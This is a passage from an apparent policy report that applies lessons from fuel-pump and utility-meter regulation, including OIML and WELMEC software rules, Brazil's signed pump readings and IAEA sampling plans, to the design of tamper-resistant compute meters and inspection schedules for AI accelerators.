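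Data centres have an advantage here, because they contain thousands of identical chips that should have similar histories. After a planned firmware update, software could check that all 20,000 accelerators had logged the same change. If 12 had logged something else, the inspector could examine those first. Software could also compare each chip's number of restarts and clock adjustments with the site's average.

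This would not catch an operator who made the same improper change on every chip, so the regulator would also have to compare each update with a list of approved firmware. A person would have to investigate the mismatches while the training run could still be stopped.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators periodically improve the software that classifies workloads and run it again on stored logs. Regulators could then catch an operator who had escaped notice in an earlier year, but only if they had kept the old logs instead of letting new ones replace them.

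## Approved software and signed readings

An audit trail can show that nobody has changed a meter's software since the last inspection, but that helps only if the software was approved to begin with. An inspector can compare a mechanical scale with its approved design by looking at the parts, but two programs can look identical on the display and count differently, so inspectors need other ways to check software.

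OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023) is the international guidance on those methods. OIML's committees use it when they write rules for particular instruments. It gives examples of acceptable designs for normal risk and for raised risk, such as when someone would have a strong motive to cheat.

### How a regulator approves software

The manufacturer must describe every relevant function and command and attest that none is hidden. Examiners read this documentation and test a working specimen. At the higher risk level, they can also inspect the source code. A compute meter would need that level, because tests alone can miss a program that detects when it is being tested and changes its behaviour, as Volkswagen's engine software did.

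Manufacturers can limit how much code needs approval by separating the "legally relevant" software, which affects or protects the measurement, from the rest. The two parts communicate through a protective interface that accepts only documented commands. For example, an electricity meter might answer a request for a reading but discard a command to change its calibration. The other software also must not delay or block the measurement.

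On an accelerator, the legally relevant part would include the code that counts operations, identifies the number format, keeps time and signs reports. The operator's own programs would stay outside it and need no approval. Current GPUs don't have this separation, and the operator can forge their counters.

The approved software has a unique identifier, such as a version number. The certificate lists the identifier and explains how to display it. Any modification to the software requires a new one. In one of OIML's examples, the first part of the version number identifies the code that counts pulses from a flow meter, the second part identifies the temperature conversion, and the third identifies the display language. An inspector can then see whether a new version affects the measurement or only changes the display language.

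### Why a version number is not enough

A fraudulent program can display the approved version number. At the higher risk level, the meter can instead calculate a checksum, a short value computed from its own code. But a fraudulent program could store the correct checksum and display that.

For remote inspections, OIML describes a test that stops a meter from reusing a stored answer. The inspector's computer sends a random number, and the meter calculates a checksum of its code and that number together. But if the meter has enough memory, a cheater could run a different program on it and calculate the checksum from a stored copy of the approved one.

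The remedy is to start the checks from a component that the operator can't change. In another example, a security chip checks the first program that runs when the meter starts. That program checks the operating system, which checks the measuring software before starting it. To run unapproved software undetected, a cheat would have to defeat the security chip or exploit a flaw in an approved program. Attestation on accelerators is based on the same idea.

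### Updating approved software

OIML distinguishes two kinds of update. A "verified update" breaks a seal, and the meter must pass a new verification before anyone uses it for trade again. A "traced update" needs no new verification. The meter checks that the software came from the certificate holder and that nobody has altered it, then installs it and logs the change. If a check fails, the meter must keep the old version or stop measuring.

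A traced update must not affect existing parameters, and only a verified update should change calibration. A compute regulator could similarly allow traced updates for security fixes and require a new test for any update that affects the count. The test need not take long, because thousands of accelerators can run a known workload at the same time.

A valid signature shows where an update came from, but the update may still have flaws. An old version with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so an operator might reinstall it to exploit the weakness. The regulator would need a way to withdraw approval from old versions, and the meter would have to reject them.

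The guidance also covers meters that use a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, change during use. In its example, the meter logs a hash of the weights after every change, and someone keeps each set of weights on file. A compute meter might need the same records if it used a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's to tell training from inference. A regulator disputing an operator's record would have to know which version of the classifier had labelled the work as inference.

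### Europe's new software guides

WELMEC, the association of legal metrology authorities in EU and EFTA states, rewrote its software guidance in 2026. Its *Software Guide* (2026) sets out the requirements, and its *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026) explains how they follow from EU law. Both documents are advisory. Examiners who have problems with the changes can use the 2025 version for another 18 months.

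An examination now starts with a list of the meter's "assets", the things that need protection. There are six kinds, and all of them would have counterparts on a compute meter:

| Asset | Example on a compute meter |
|---|---|
| Software | Firmware that counts operations |
| Parameters | Setting that decides whether padding counts |
| Measurement data | Raw counts on their way from the circuits to the firmware |
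| Measurement result | Total in the report to the regulator |
| Evidence of an intervention | Change log |
| Inscriptions | Serial number and approval number |

Every copy of an asset needs protection, whether it is in memory, in storage or in transit. The 2025 guide applied its long-term storage rules only to measurement data, but the new guide also applies them to stored software, settings and logs. The type of protection must also suit where the copy is. For example, WELMEC notes that a physical seal can't guarantee the origin of data that a meter sends wirelessly to cloud storage.

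"Protection" means that a change is either impossible or detectable. A password alone is not protection, because anyone who knows it can make a change without leaving a trace. This matters a great deal in a data centre, where the operator normally has all the passwords.

If a meter relies on detection, it must check itself periodically. When it finds an unauthorised change to its software or settings, it has to switch off its display and make clear that its results are invalid. Under WELMEC's rules, the manufacturer must also address 13 general kinds of attack, such as replacing a component or intercepting data between two parts of the meter.

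The manufacturer can show that its protection is adequate by using a solution that WELMEC has already accepted, or by designing its own and submitting a risk assessment. Compute meters would need the second option at first, since no solution for them has been accepted yet. However, the manufacturer chooses who performs the assessment. That is a greater worry when the manufacturer is also the operator, as Google is when it trains models on chips it designed. An examiner still has to check the assessment, and for a compute meter the examiner should probably commission its own attacks on it.

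WELMEC also sorts meters into risk classes. The default, class C, requires protection against simple, widely available tools such as text editors. Class D requires protection against professional programming tools, and class E adds an examination that usually includes the source code. AI companies employ highly skilled programmers, so a compute meter would need at least class E.

In class F, the strictest, the device contains only legally relevant software. An accelerator could never qualify, because its purpose is to run the operator's programs. A separate guarantee processor that only monitors and reports could qualify, which is another argument for keeping the meter off the main chip.

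### The frauds behind Brazil's reform

Signatures are one of several options in the international guidance, but Brazil requires them for new designs of electronic fuel pump that calculate the price. The current rules are in *Portaria nº 227, de 26 de maio de 2022* (2022), an order from Inmetro, the national metrology institute.

*Certificação Digital como Ferramenta de Segurança para Medidores Inteligentes*, by Melo, Machado and colleagues, most of whom work at the institute, describes the frauds that the reform was meant to stop. It cites an estimate that measurement fraud of all kinds costs Brazil about $300 million a year. Between 2013 and 2016, inspectors catalogued 18 methods of cheating with fuel pumps. There were too many pumps, spread too widely, to inspect frequently, and a cheat could often switch the fraud off when an inspector was about to arrive.

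Many of the frauds targeted the pulser, a device that converts the rotation of the pump's meter into electronic pulses. Suppose a pulser produces 100 pulses per litre of fuel and a driver receives 30 litres. An added circuit that inserts 150 extra pulses would make the display show 31.5 litres.

Other cheats altered the pulser's reading rather than the pulser itself. They reprogrammed the station's management system, an external computer that exchanges data with the pump, to intercept the reading, increase it, and send it back to the display.

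Inmetro approved a new regulation for pumps in December 2016. According to Melo and colleagues, a 2018 revision added the two central requirements: the pump must sign its reading as close as possible to the point of measurement, and it must have an official digital certificate. The 2022 order consolidated these rules.

### How a Brazilian pump signs a sale

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device signs data with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one digit of the signed data, the check fails.

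In the new pumps, the pulser is a sealed unit with its own private key. Inmetro's order sets out what happens at each sale:

1. Before fuel flows, the pump confirms that its display has the sealed unit's identity and public key on record.
2. The sealed unit converts the meter's signals into a volume.
3. At the end of the sale, or if the flow stops for more than 60 seconds, the unit signs a packet of data and sends it to the display. The packet includes the measured volume, the volume and price charged, the time, the calibration constant and a sale number that only goes up.
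4. The display checks the signature and compares the measured volume with the volume charged.
5. If either check fails, the pump blocks the unit until an authorised technician has dealt with the problem.

The signature prevents the fraud committed through the management system, because that computer can't sign an altered reading. It would not stop someone from adding pulses before the unit signs the reading, so the unit also needs its tamper-resistant case. Melo and colleagues describe a case that makes the device useless if someone breaks it open. Nobody may repair the unit, and a faulty one goes back to the manufacturer.

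Signing early also reduces the amount of software that needs protection. Once the unit has signed the reading, other programs can store or transmit it but can't change it unnoticed. For compute, this is a reason to sign the count next to the counting circuits, before it reaches the operator's computer.

A signed packet can still contain a false time or price, because both come from the pump's controller, outside the sealed unit. For these values, the signature shows only what the controller supplied. A compute meter that took the time from the operator's computer would have the same weakness. The operator could set the clock forward to evade a rule such as Petrie and Aarne's three-month delay on outside data.

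A signature protects a reading after the meter has made it, but can't correct a wrong measurement. If a cheat altered the mechanism so that the shaft turned 5% too far for each litre, the sealed unit would sign a volume 5% too high. Inmetro therefore still requires a seal on the connection to the shaft, and inspectors still measure the fuel.

### Who certifies the pump and who can check it

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an inspector needs to know that a public key belongs to a genuine pump. A trusted authority can confirm this by signing a statement called a digital certificate. In 2018, Brazil added a certificate type for regulated measuring instruments to its national certificate system.

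As Melo and colleagues describe it, an inspection body tests each new pump at the factory, confirms that it has the right keys, and sends its details to a certificate authority. The authority issues a certificate, which the manufacturer loads into the pump. A pump loaded with another pump's certificate would not work. When the pump reaches a station, the installer reports its location, its owner and the identity of its sealed unit. Inspectors later check that all three still match.

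Giving each meter its own key also limits the damage from a successful attack. In one of OIML's examples for normal risk, the sender and receiver of a reading keep the same secret number in their program code. If every meter of that design used the same number, anyone who extracted it from one could forge readings from all of them. Each Brazilian pump has its own private key, so someone who extracted it could forge readings only from that pump.

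Inspectors connect to the pump by Bluetooth. They can read its logs, check the software in the sealed unit and the display, and retrieve the signed packet from the latest sale. An inspector who arrives unannounced could examine a sale to a real customer before running any test. If the connection doesn't work properly, the pump must go out of service until a technician repairs it, so an owner can't avoid the check by disabling the connection.

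Inspectors can identify the approved software without the regulator keeping a copy of the code. The manufacturer shows examiners its source code during type approval and then stores it securely. Inmetro publishes hashes of the approved programs and of the stored package, and the manufacturer must periodically prove that it still has the package. Chip makers, which guard their designs closely, might accept a similar arrangement.

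Drivers have a simpler check, because the display must signal when the signature is valid. This helps detect an altered reading, but a fraudulent display could show the signal after every sale. Melo and colleagues propose keeping the signature with the record through to the printed receipt, so that a driver could check it with software that the station doesn't control.

### What an accelerator signs

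Nvidia's H100 and its successors already have part of this system. Each chip contains a unique private key, and Nvidia certifies the matching public key. For attestation, a checker sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and hashes of the chip's firmware and settings. The checker confirms that the certificate is valid and compares the hashes with Nvidia's reference values.

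A cloud customer can use remote attestation to confirm that a genuine GPU with the expected firmware will process its confidential data. It was not designed to show a regulator how much computing the chip has done.

| Question | Brazilian fuel pump | Attestation on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the device sign? | Details of each sale, including the measured volume | Hashes of its firmware and settings |
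| Whose key does it use? | The sealed unit's own | The chip's own |
| Who certifies the key? | An authority in the national certificate system | Nvidia |
| How can a checker recognise an old record? | The sale number only goes up | The report contains the checker's random number |
| What does the signature leave out? | Whether the meter turned the shaft correctly | How many operations the chip performed, and for which program |

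A chip could pass attestation every day of a 90-day training run without revealing that the run took place. Proving that the firmware is genuine does not give it a trustworthy counter if it lacks one. Researchers have also demonstrated physical attacks that defeat this kind of protection on commercial hardware.

A compute meter would need to sign its reading, as the pump does, and also prove which firmware produced it. Each report could contain the chip's identity, a hash of the metering firmware, the running total for each number format, a report number and the inspector's random number, so that the operator could not omit a report or send an old one with a lower total.

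Having Nvidia as the certifier is convenient for a domestic regulator that trusts the company, but rival states would have to agree on who should hold the keys.

### Fifteen years to replace a fuel pump

Brazil's order originally allowed pumps of the old design to have their first meter verification, and so enter service, until 15 December 2022. Inmetro extended this to March 2023 in an amendment dated five days after the deadline. In November 2023, it moved the date to March 2028. It also gave pumps already in use five more years:

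| Year the pump was made | Last verification under the original 2022 order | Last verification since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 or earlier | 2024 | 2029 |
| 2005 to 2007 | 2026 | 2031 |
| 2008 to 2011 | 2028 | 2033 |
| 2012 to 2015 | 2029 | 2034 |
| 2016 to 2018 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2019 or later | 2033 | 2038 |

The amended schedule gives owners 15 years, from 2023 to 2038, to replace or convert the last old pumps. The final deadline comes about 22 years after the 2016 regulation. As of December 2026, the amended schedule has not yet required owners to retire any pump because of its age, though the original schedule would have retired the oldest group by now. A station can still buy an old-design pump until March 2028 and use it for another ten years.

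Owners can convert an old pump only if the company that holds the original design approval asks for permission. If that company no longer exists, nobody can convert its pumps. Accelerators from a failed chip maker could have the same problem, because anyone else might be unable to sign new firmware for them. Even new firmware can't add a missing counting circuit, but a new network card with a guarantee processor might make some older servers usable.

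The order is stricter with owners caught using fraudulent pumps. Since an amendment in March 2025, they have had to replace the pump with one that meets the new rules, as well as pay any fine. The 2023 amendment had delayed this duty until 2028 as well. A compute regulator could likewise start with operators that have broken the rules, instead of giving everyone the same deadline.

### How long accelerators would take

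Ansari cites a much shorter estimate for chips with built-in metering, with development taking 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four years. If work began in January 2027, such chips would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035.

There is good reason to expect chips to turn over faster than pumps. AI developers replace accelerators because new ones do more work. A new pump delivers no more fuel than an old one, so a station owner gains little by replacing it, and a dishonest owner loses money. But the two periods are not strictly comparable, because Brazil's schedule runs until the last old pump is gone, whereas the estimate for chips ends when enough new ones are in use.

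The date when sales of unmetered chips end is especially important because computing capacity is growing. Suppose the world's accelerator capacity doubles every year and nobody retires old chips. Four years after the sales end, unmetered chips would make up only a sixteenth of the total. But each year of delay would double the unmetered capacity, so a five-year delay like Brazil's would multiply it by 32.

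Even a small share could matter under a fixed cap. The site in the earlier example could perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days whether its chips were new or ten years old. A regulator would therefore have to register old chips and track them until their owners scrapped them.

Until then, the regulator could assume that every unmetered chip runs at its peak rate, as it would for a chip with a broken seal. For an operator at 40% utilisation, an unmetered chip would use up the permitted total two and a half times as fast as a metered one. This would give honest operators a reason to replace old chips before the deadline.

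## Periodic tests, surprise visits and sampling

Approved software can still sign a wrong reading if the parts that feed it have worn or someone has altered them, so regulators re-verify meters already in use. For accelerators, a calculation of known size can serve as the test. Deciding when to test, and which of many thousands of chips to test, is harder.

### How regulators set the interval

A meter's verification is valid for a limited time. OIML's *Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017) explains that the period reflects the regulator's confidence that a type of meter will stay accurate, usually after long experience with that type in use.

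Germany's default verification period is two years, according to *Hinweis zu Prüffristen*, a notice from the grid operator wesernetz. The verification offices of Saxony (Eichbehörde Sachsen, 2022) and North Rhine-Westphalia (LBME NRW, 2023) list periods for particular instruments. Britain sets no fixed life for modern household meters. Instead, energy suppliers have samples tested under the Office for Product Safety & Standards' *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook* (2024). Gas meters are sampled more often because their accuracy is more likely to change with age.

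| Instrument | Interval |
|---|---|
| Taximeter, Germany | 1 year |
| Fuel pump, Germany | 2 years |
| Fuel pump, Los Angeles County, 1999 | 1 year as a goal, about 14 months in practice |
| Electronic electricity meter, Germany | 8 years, longer if a sample passes |
| Electricity meter with a rotating disc, Germany | 16 years, plus 5 each time a sample passes |
| Household gas meter, Britain | Sample every 3 years |
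| Household electricity meter, Britain | Sample every 6 years |

Meters that measure larger quantities are checked more closely. MARCOGAZ's *Inspection of Gas Meters in Use* (2026), a survey by a European gas-industry association, found that most grid operators first check a small meter after 10 to 20 years but check larger ones more often and at more flow rates. Belgium's gas transmission operator tests all its meters every year. For some industrial equipment in Spain, the interval between checks shrinks from four years to six months as the customer's consumption rises.

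By that logic a large data centre should be near the top of the list. The interval between tests of its compute meters should depend on how long a prohibited training run would take, because an operator can tamper with a meter the day after it passes. Tampering and firmware updates are the main reasons to retest these meters. Wear is the wrong basis for the interval because digital counters don't drift.

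### One sample for a whole batch

Testing every household meter would mean removing millions of them, so many regulators test a sample and apply the result to the whole batch. OIML describes the procedure for countries that have no rules of their own. The meters in a batch must have the same manufacturer, model, accuracy class and type approval, and be about the same age. The official body picks the sample or supervises the selection, and every meter must have the same chance of being chosen. Nobody may repair or adjust a meter between its removal and the test.

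For a batch of 10,001 to 35,000 electricity meters, the sample is 200. If ten or fewer fail, the whole batch stays in use, normally for an additional half of the original period. If more fail, the owner must take the whole batch out of service before the original period ends. A batch in which 8% of the meters are faulty has about a 10% chance of passing. OIML calls the choice of that percentage "purely political", since a stricter limit protects consumers better but requires a larger sample.

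The British scheme also uses the size of the errors. For a sample of 200, the gap between the average error and the legal limit must be at least 1.70 standard deviations. With a limit of 1%, an average error of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.4%, the gap is two standard deviations and the batch passes. If the average error rises to 0.4%, the gap falls to 1.5 standard deviations and the batch fails, although about 93% of its meters are still within the limit.

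Accelerators would form very uniform batches, so a test of 200 chips after a firmware update could reveal a counting error shared by a whole site. Rejecting the batch might then shut the site down. Dutch grid operators had a similar worry when smart meters arrived in huge batches, and MARCOGAZ reports that they now use the trend in the errors to predict failures. A compute regulator would often have an easier remedy, because the manufacturer could correct the firmware and the inspector could test again.

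These schemes are designed to find worn or badly made meters and would be poor at finding fraud. Suppose an operator has altered 500 of 20,000 meters (2.5%). A sample of 200 would contain five of them on average, and the batch would have about a 99% chance of passing. British suppliers also collect the sample meters themselves, sometimes from stock that is no longer connected to customers. The Office for Product Safety & Standards may exclude up to four meters from a sample of 200 if their errors are more than twice the limit. Excluding them may be sensible when testing how a batch is ageing, but those meters would be the best lead in a fraud investigation.

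### Varying the test

A meter can be accurate at one load and wrong at another. OIML therefore recommends testing electricity meters at four levels of current and checking that they record nothing when no current flows. When testing gas meters, regulators may skip the lowest flow rate, at which mechanical meters often read low, because most gas passes through at higher rates.

Fixed test points are adequate for meters that haven't been rigged, but a cheat who knows the points needs the meter to be accurate only there, as with the Los Angeles pumps. Britain publishes both its load points and its testing calendar.

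For an accelerator, the inspector's software could randomly choose the number format, matrix sizes, test length and start time. One test might multiply large 16-bit matrices for four minutes. Another might alternate between multiplying small 8-bit matrices of awkward dimensions and idle periods, when the count should not rise. The mix should resemble the site's ordinary work.

Altered firmware might still detect a stream of bare matrix multiplications, because few customers would run one. A better test would use the operator's own work. After the meter has signed its count for the day, the inspector picks a few minutes of that day's training at random and has the same calculation repeated on a chip with a trustworthy meter. The firmware cannot treat those minutes differently, because the inspector picks them only after they have been run. The operator would have to keep the code and data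 needed to repeat the work, though both could stay on site.

One such test is not enough. Suppose the altered firmware counts 90% of the operations correctly and only half of the rest, which lowers the total by 5%. A test chosen at random from the site's operations has a 10% chance of checking the undercounted work. With 29 tests, the chance that at least one checks it is 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95%. At five minutes each, the 29 tests would take less than two and a half hours.

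### Known dates and random dates

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre every 14 months, as they visited fuel stations in Los Angeles County, and the operator knows the dates. If the operator altered its meters and began a 90-day training run the day after a visit, it would have about 11 months after the run ended to restore the meters before the next visit.

If visits are equally frequent on average but each day has the same 1-in-426 chance of one, the chance of at least one visit during the 90-day run is 1 − (1 − 1/426)^90, or about 19%. That is much better than zero but may not deter anyone.

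| Average time between random visits | Chance of at least one during a 90-day run |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 19% |
| 6 months | 39% |
| 3 months | 63% |
| 30 days | 95% |

A quota would make random visits more predictable. If the regulator visited each site once every calendar year, on a random date, an operator visited in March would know that no other visit would come that year. Without a quota, random visits averaging one every 14 months would leave about 8% of sites unvisited for three years. A regulator could avoid such long gaps by adding random visits to a fixed schedule, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the right to do something similar at nuclear sites.

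In its safeguards, the system for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, the IAEA (2022) distinguishes random inspections, held on dates chosen by chance, from short-notice inspections and from unannounced ones, which the state learns of only when the inspectors arrive. The amount of notice matters a great deal for compute. An operator might restore the firmware on every chip with one remote command, so an hour's warning could be enough to hide tampering. Opened enclosures and missing chips would take longer to hide. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, mentions only "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require random dates.

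At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA combines random, short-notice inspections with "mailbox" declarations. The operator submits its operating data in near real time, before it knows whether an inspector will come, so it can't adjust the figures to suit the visit. A data centre could similarly declare every hour which job each accelerator was running. An inspector who arrived at three o'clock could check the chips against the two o'clock declaration.

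The IAEA also inspects several sites at once to catch "borrowing", in which one site lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. An operator could likewise move accelerators that had not been tampered with to whichever site was expecting a visit. Either simultaneous inspections or a record of each chip's identity and location would prevent this.

### What continuous records add

An inspector can catch cheating after it ends if it leaves lasting evidence. When the IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an event, it includes the time that the evidence remains detectable. If a 90-day run left evidence that lasted another year, a random visit on any of those 455 days could reveal it. With an average of one visit every 14 months, the chance of such a visit would rise from 19% to 66%. If the evidence lasted more than 14 months after the run, even visits made every 14 months on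 known dates would come in time to find it.

This makes a long-lived log as valuable as many more visits. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes memory snapshots like those in Petrie and Aarne's audits, taken at random times so that the developer can't swap in a different model just before each one. With one snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that a chip recorded nothing while working on a 90-day run is only about 1 in 8,000. An inspector could find the evidence months later.

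Shavit assumes that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to check a random sample of chips for damage. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, he estimates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more chips or more time, so 60 inspections a year would be enough for runs about 13 times as large.

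If inspectors read the log only on their visits, they may still discover a run long after it has finished. Continuous readings can shorten this delay. *A Contemplation on Electricity Meters In-Service Surveillance Assisted by Remote Error Monitoring* (Nakutis and Kaškonas, 2020) argues that monitoring electricity meters' errors remotely could help identify failing batches promptly.

Inspectors can also test accelerators remotely by sending them workloads over a network. Suppose an operator has altered 1% of a site's meters. With 25 remote tests a week on randomly chosen chips, the chance of reaching an altered meter would be about 53% within three weeks and 96% over a 90-day training run. The regulator would then have a good chance of finding the fraud in time to stop the run. But an operator might redirect the test to an untouched chip, and inspectors can't check a physical seal remotely,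 so some visits would still be necessary.

### How many devices to check

An inspector looking for fraud only needs a sample large enough to include one altered meter, because a single one justifies a full investigation. The inspector does not have to estimate how many meters are wrong. The IAEA uses this principle to decide how many nuclear items to check.

Suppose that a site has N devices, that the operator has tampered with D of them, and that the inspector checks n at random. Any one altered device has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping selection. The chance b that all D escape is therefore roughly

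b = (1 − n/N)^D.

Taking the Dth root of both sides and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − b^(1/D)),

rounded up to a whole number.

*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, applies the formula to a reactor with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA wants to detect the loss of 75 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. A state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies to obtain that much. For a 50% chance of detection, the inspector must check 100 × (1 − 0.5^(1/15)) assemblies, which rounds up to five.

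The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed. If one altered device is outside the sample, all n checks fall on the other N − 1 devices, so the next altered device is slightly more likely to be checked. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation saves at most three checks in the cases that matter for safeguards.

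For a site with 50,000 accelerators and an accepted 5% chance of missing all the tampering, the formula gives:

| Altered meters | Checks needed if each check is certain to catch tampering | Checks needed if each check catches half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 500 | 299 | 598 |
| 100 | 1,476 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 12,944 | 25,887 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of meters altered, not the size of the site. If an operator altered 5,000 of 500,000 meters, about 300 checks would again be enough.

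Detecting tampering with ten meters would take almost 13,000 checks, but an operator could hide little computing with ten chips. Even if each chip ran at 10^15 FLOP per second for 90 days and its meter recorded nothing, the hidden total would be only about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% of the 7 × 10^25 cap in the earlier example. As in nuclear safeguards, the regulator should first decide what amount is worth detecting and calculate D from it. To hide 10% of the cap, an operator would have to stop the meters on at least 900 chips from recording, and about 170 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This reasoning fails if a single device adds up the counts of many chips, because altering that device could hide the work of them all. Inspectors should therefore check every such device.

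Spreading the tampering over several sites does not help the operator. The IAEA (1982) technical manual proves this for separate groups of nuclear items, provided that inspectors calculate every group's sample from the same D and b. Suppose an operator alters 300 meters at one site and 200 at another, and inspectors at both sites plan to detect 500. The operator has a 17% chance of escaping detection at the first site and a 30% chance at the second, but only a 5% chance of escaping at both. The manual also treats inspection as a game in which the cheat chooses the best place to hide the tampering and the inspector chooses the best response, and it arrives at almost the same sample sizes.

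The last column of the table allows for imperfect checks. If a check catches an altered meter with probability p, the formula's result has to be divided by p. This works only if each altered meter has an independent chance of being caught. If the test cannot detect half of the known tampering methods and the operator uses one of those, no number of checks will find the tampering.

### What the formula assumes

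The chips must be selected at random, and an inspector can easily undermine this for the sake of convenience. Suppose the 500 altered chips are all in seven of the site's 695 racks, each of which holds 72 chips. To save walking, an inspector might pick five racks at random and examine all 360 chips in them. That is more than the 299 checks in the table, but the chance of finding an altered chip would be only about 5%, because the inspector made only five random choices. Choosing 299 individual chips at random would give a 95% chance, however the operator had arranged the altered ones.

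The inspector must also be able to reach every device. An operator that could declare 500 accelerators unavailable for repairs would include the altered ones among them. OIML limits a similar problem with household meters. Randomly chosen spares can replace meters that are damaged, lost or have broken protective marks, but only up to 6% of the sample. Meters that inspectors cannot get to are exempt from that limit, presumably because some customers are never at home. A compute regulator should not copy this exemption, and could instead count every unavailable chip as altered until an inspector had tested it.

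The operator must not learn which chips are in the sample until it is too late to repair or replace them. The list of devices must also be complete, because a chip missing from it cannot be selected.

Finally, the formula covers a single visit and only tampering detectable that day. If 500 meters among 50,000 chips are altered during a 90-day run and the tampering leaves no lasting trace, random visits every 14 months on average, with 299 checks each, have about an 18% chance of exposing it. Checking all 50,000 chips on each visit would raise the chance only to 19%. Making the same 299 checks every 30 days on average would raise it to about 94%.

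## What inspection costs and when it deters

Whether the prospect of an inspection deters an operator from tampering also depends on the consequences of being caught. The regulator has to find the money and staff for frequent inspections.

### When cheating pays

Arteaga and Flores (2011), in *Regulation, competition and fraud*, a study of Mexican fuel stations, start from an idea that the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968. A firm compares what it would gain by cheating with the likely cost of punishment. If it cares only about money, cheating pays when

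G > p(F + R),

where G is the gain, p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine and R is the part of the gain that a caught cheat has to repay.

If a caught cheat always repays everything, R equals G, and the fine must be at least G(1 − p)/p to deter cheating. If a caught cheat repays nothing, the fine must be at least G/p. The table applies both formulas to an operator that tampers with its meters during a 90-day training run, assuming that any visit during the run would expose the tampering.

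| Average time between random visits | Chance of being caught | Smallest deterrent fine if the operator repays its gain | Smallest deterrent fine if it repays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 19% | 4.2 times the gain | 5.2 times the gain |
| 6 months | 39% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 3 months | 63% | 0.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 30 days | 95% | 0.05 times | 1.05 times |

By this standard, the civil settlement in the Los Angeles pump case was too low to deter fraud. It was $640,000, against an estimated $1 million in drivers' losses, so someone planning a similar fraud could expect to keep about $360,000 even if they were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in two, the settlement would have to exceed $2 million to make the fraud unprofitable. This calculation leaves out legal fees, lost customers and the criminal charges, and the prospect of prison may deter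 an individual far more than a fine deters a company.

### Why most Mexican stations were honest anyway

Mexican fuel stations had even less to fear from fines. In *Essays in Regulatory Economics*, Guerrero (2011) estimated the gains of Mexico City stations that inspectors caught selling short measure in the first half of 2006. On average, a station had altered 3.6 pumps to deliver 30 millilitres too little per litre, which earned it about $32,000 a year. The average fine was $6,000 and inspectors came about twice a year, so a station fined on every visit would have paid $12,000 a year, or 37% of its gain.

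Most stations did not pay even that. Nationally, more than 900 inspections found violations in 2006, but the courts imposed fines in only 278 of those cases. If courts imposed fines at the same rate in Mexico City, the expected fine was about 11% of the gain.

Cheating was common. Arteaga and Flores describe 394 test purchases that the consumer protection agency, Profeco, made in 17 states in 2005 and 2006 without telling the stations. In about 37% of them the station delivered too little fuel, and in only one did it deliver too much, which is too lopsided to be honest error. The law barred Profeco from using these tests to punish anyone, because inspectors whose findings could lead to a fine had to identify themselves first.

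The fines gave stations little reason to be honest, yet about 70% of official inspections in early 2006 found nothing wrong. Some cheats may have switched the fraud off when the inspector introduced himself, and some owners think cheating is wrong. Guerrero also points to a 1988 model by the economist Harrington, in which the regulator moves every firm it catches into a group that it inspects more often and punishes more severely. A firm may then obey the rules to stay out of that group, even if the fine for a first offence is small. Profeco seems to have done something similar, since stations that had failed their last inspection were more likely to get another.

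In August 2006, Profeco began publishing every station's inspection history online, with a red, yellow or green rating. Guerrero studied the effect on 2,683 stations in the 48 largest municipalities over three years. He estimates that the website reduced the probability of a violation by 20%, or about six percentage points. Local newspapers then printed lists of offenders, which had no clear effect on stations in general. But among stations that had already failed an inspection, the website and the newspapers each reduced violations by an estimated 27%.

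The website estimate is less secure in one respect, because the site covered every station from the same day and left no comparison group. The newspaper lists appeared at different times in different places, which allows a better comparison. But Guerrero chose the repeat offenders because they had failed before the first list came out, and a group chosen that way tends to look better afterwards even if its behavior hasn't changed.

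Stations named in a newspaper lost just 2.2% to 2.4% of their sales, and only for that month. Guerrero values the loss at about $500, or 15% of an average fine, and suspects that owners feared a lasting bad reputation if their names kept appearing. An AI developer might have less to fear from publicity, because its customers lose nothing when it exceeds a compute cap and may prefer the stronger model.

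### What weights and measures offices spend

A regulator that can't raise fines can try to catch more cheats, but that takes inspectors. Los Angeles County had 25 in 1999 for its 52,000 pumps at 2,291 stations, according to the Los Angeles Times. To test every pump once in 14 months, each inspector had to test about seven per working day, as well as check grocery scales, taximeters and the odometers of rental cars. Neighbouring Orange County visited stations every other year and usually put those with good records on the slower schedule.

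Michigan spent more on inspecting gas pumps. The Detroit News' *Wrangling renegade gas pumps* (2007) reports that the state added ten inspectors in 2006, for a total of 30, and carried out more than 53,000 inspections, more than in the previous three years combined. Pumps delivered too little fuel in 1.8% of cases between 2001 and 2005, and in 0.7% in 2006.

The extra inspections probably caused some of the drop in the failure rate. A firm that calibrates pumps said its business had nearly doubled in two years because clients knew that inspectors would come. But no one compared the results with those of a state that had not added inspectors. The mix of stations inspected also changed, as nearly one in ten received its first visit in at least five years. If inspectors had previously gone mostly to suspicious stations, visiting more ordinary ones would have lowered the failure rate even if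 no pumps had improved.

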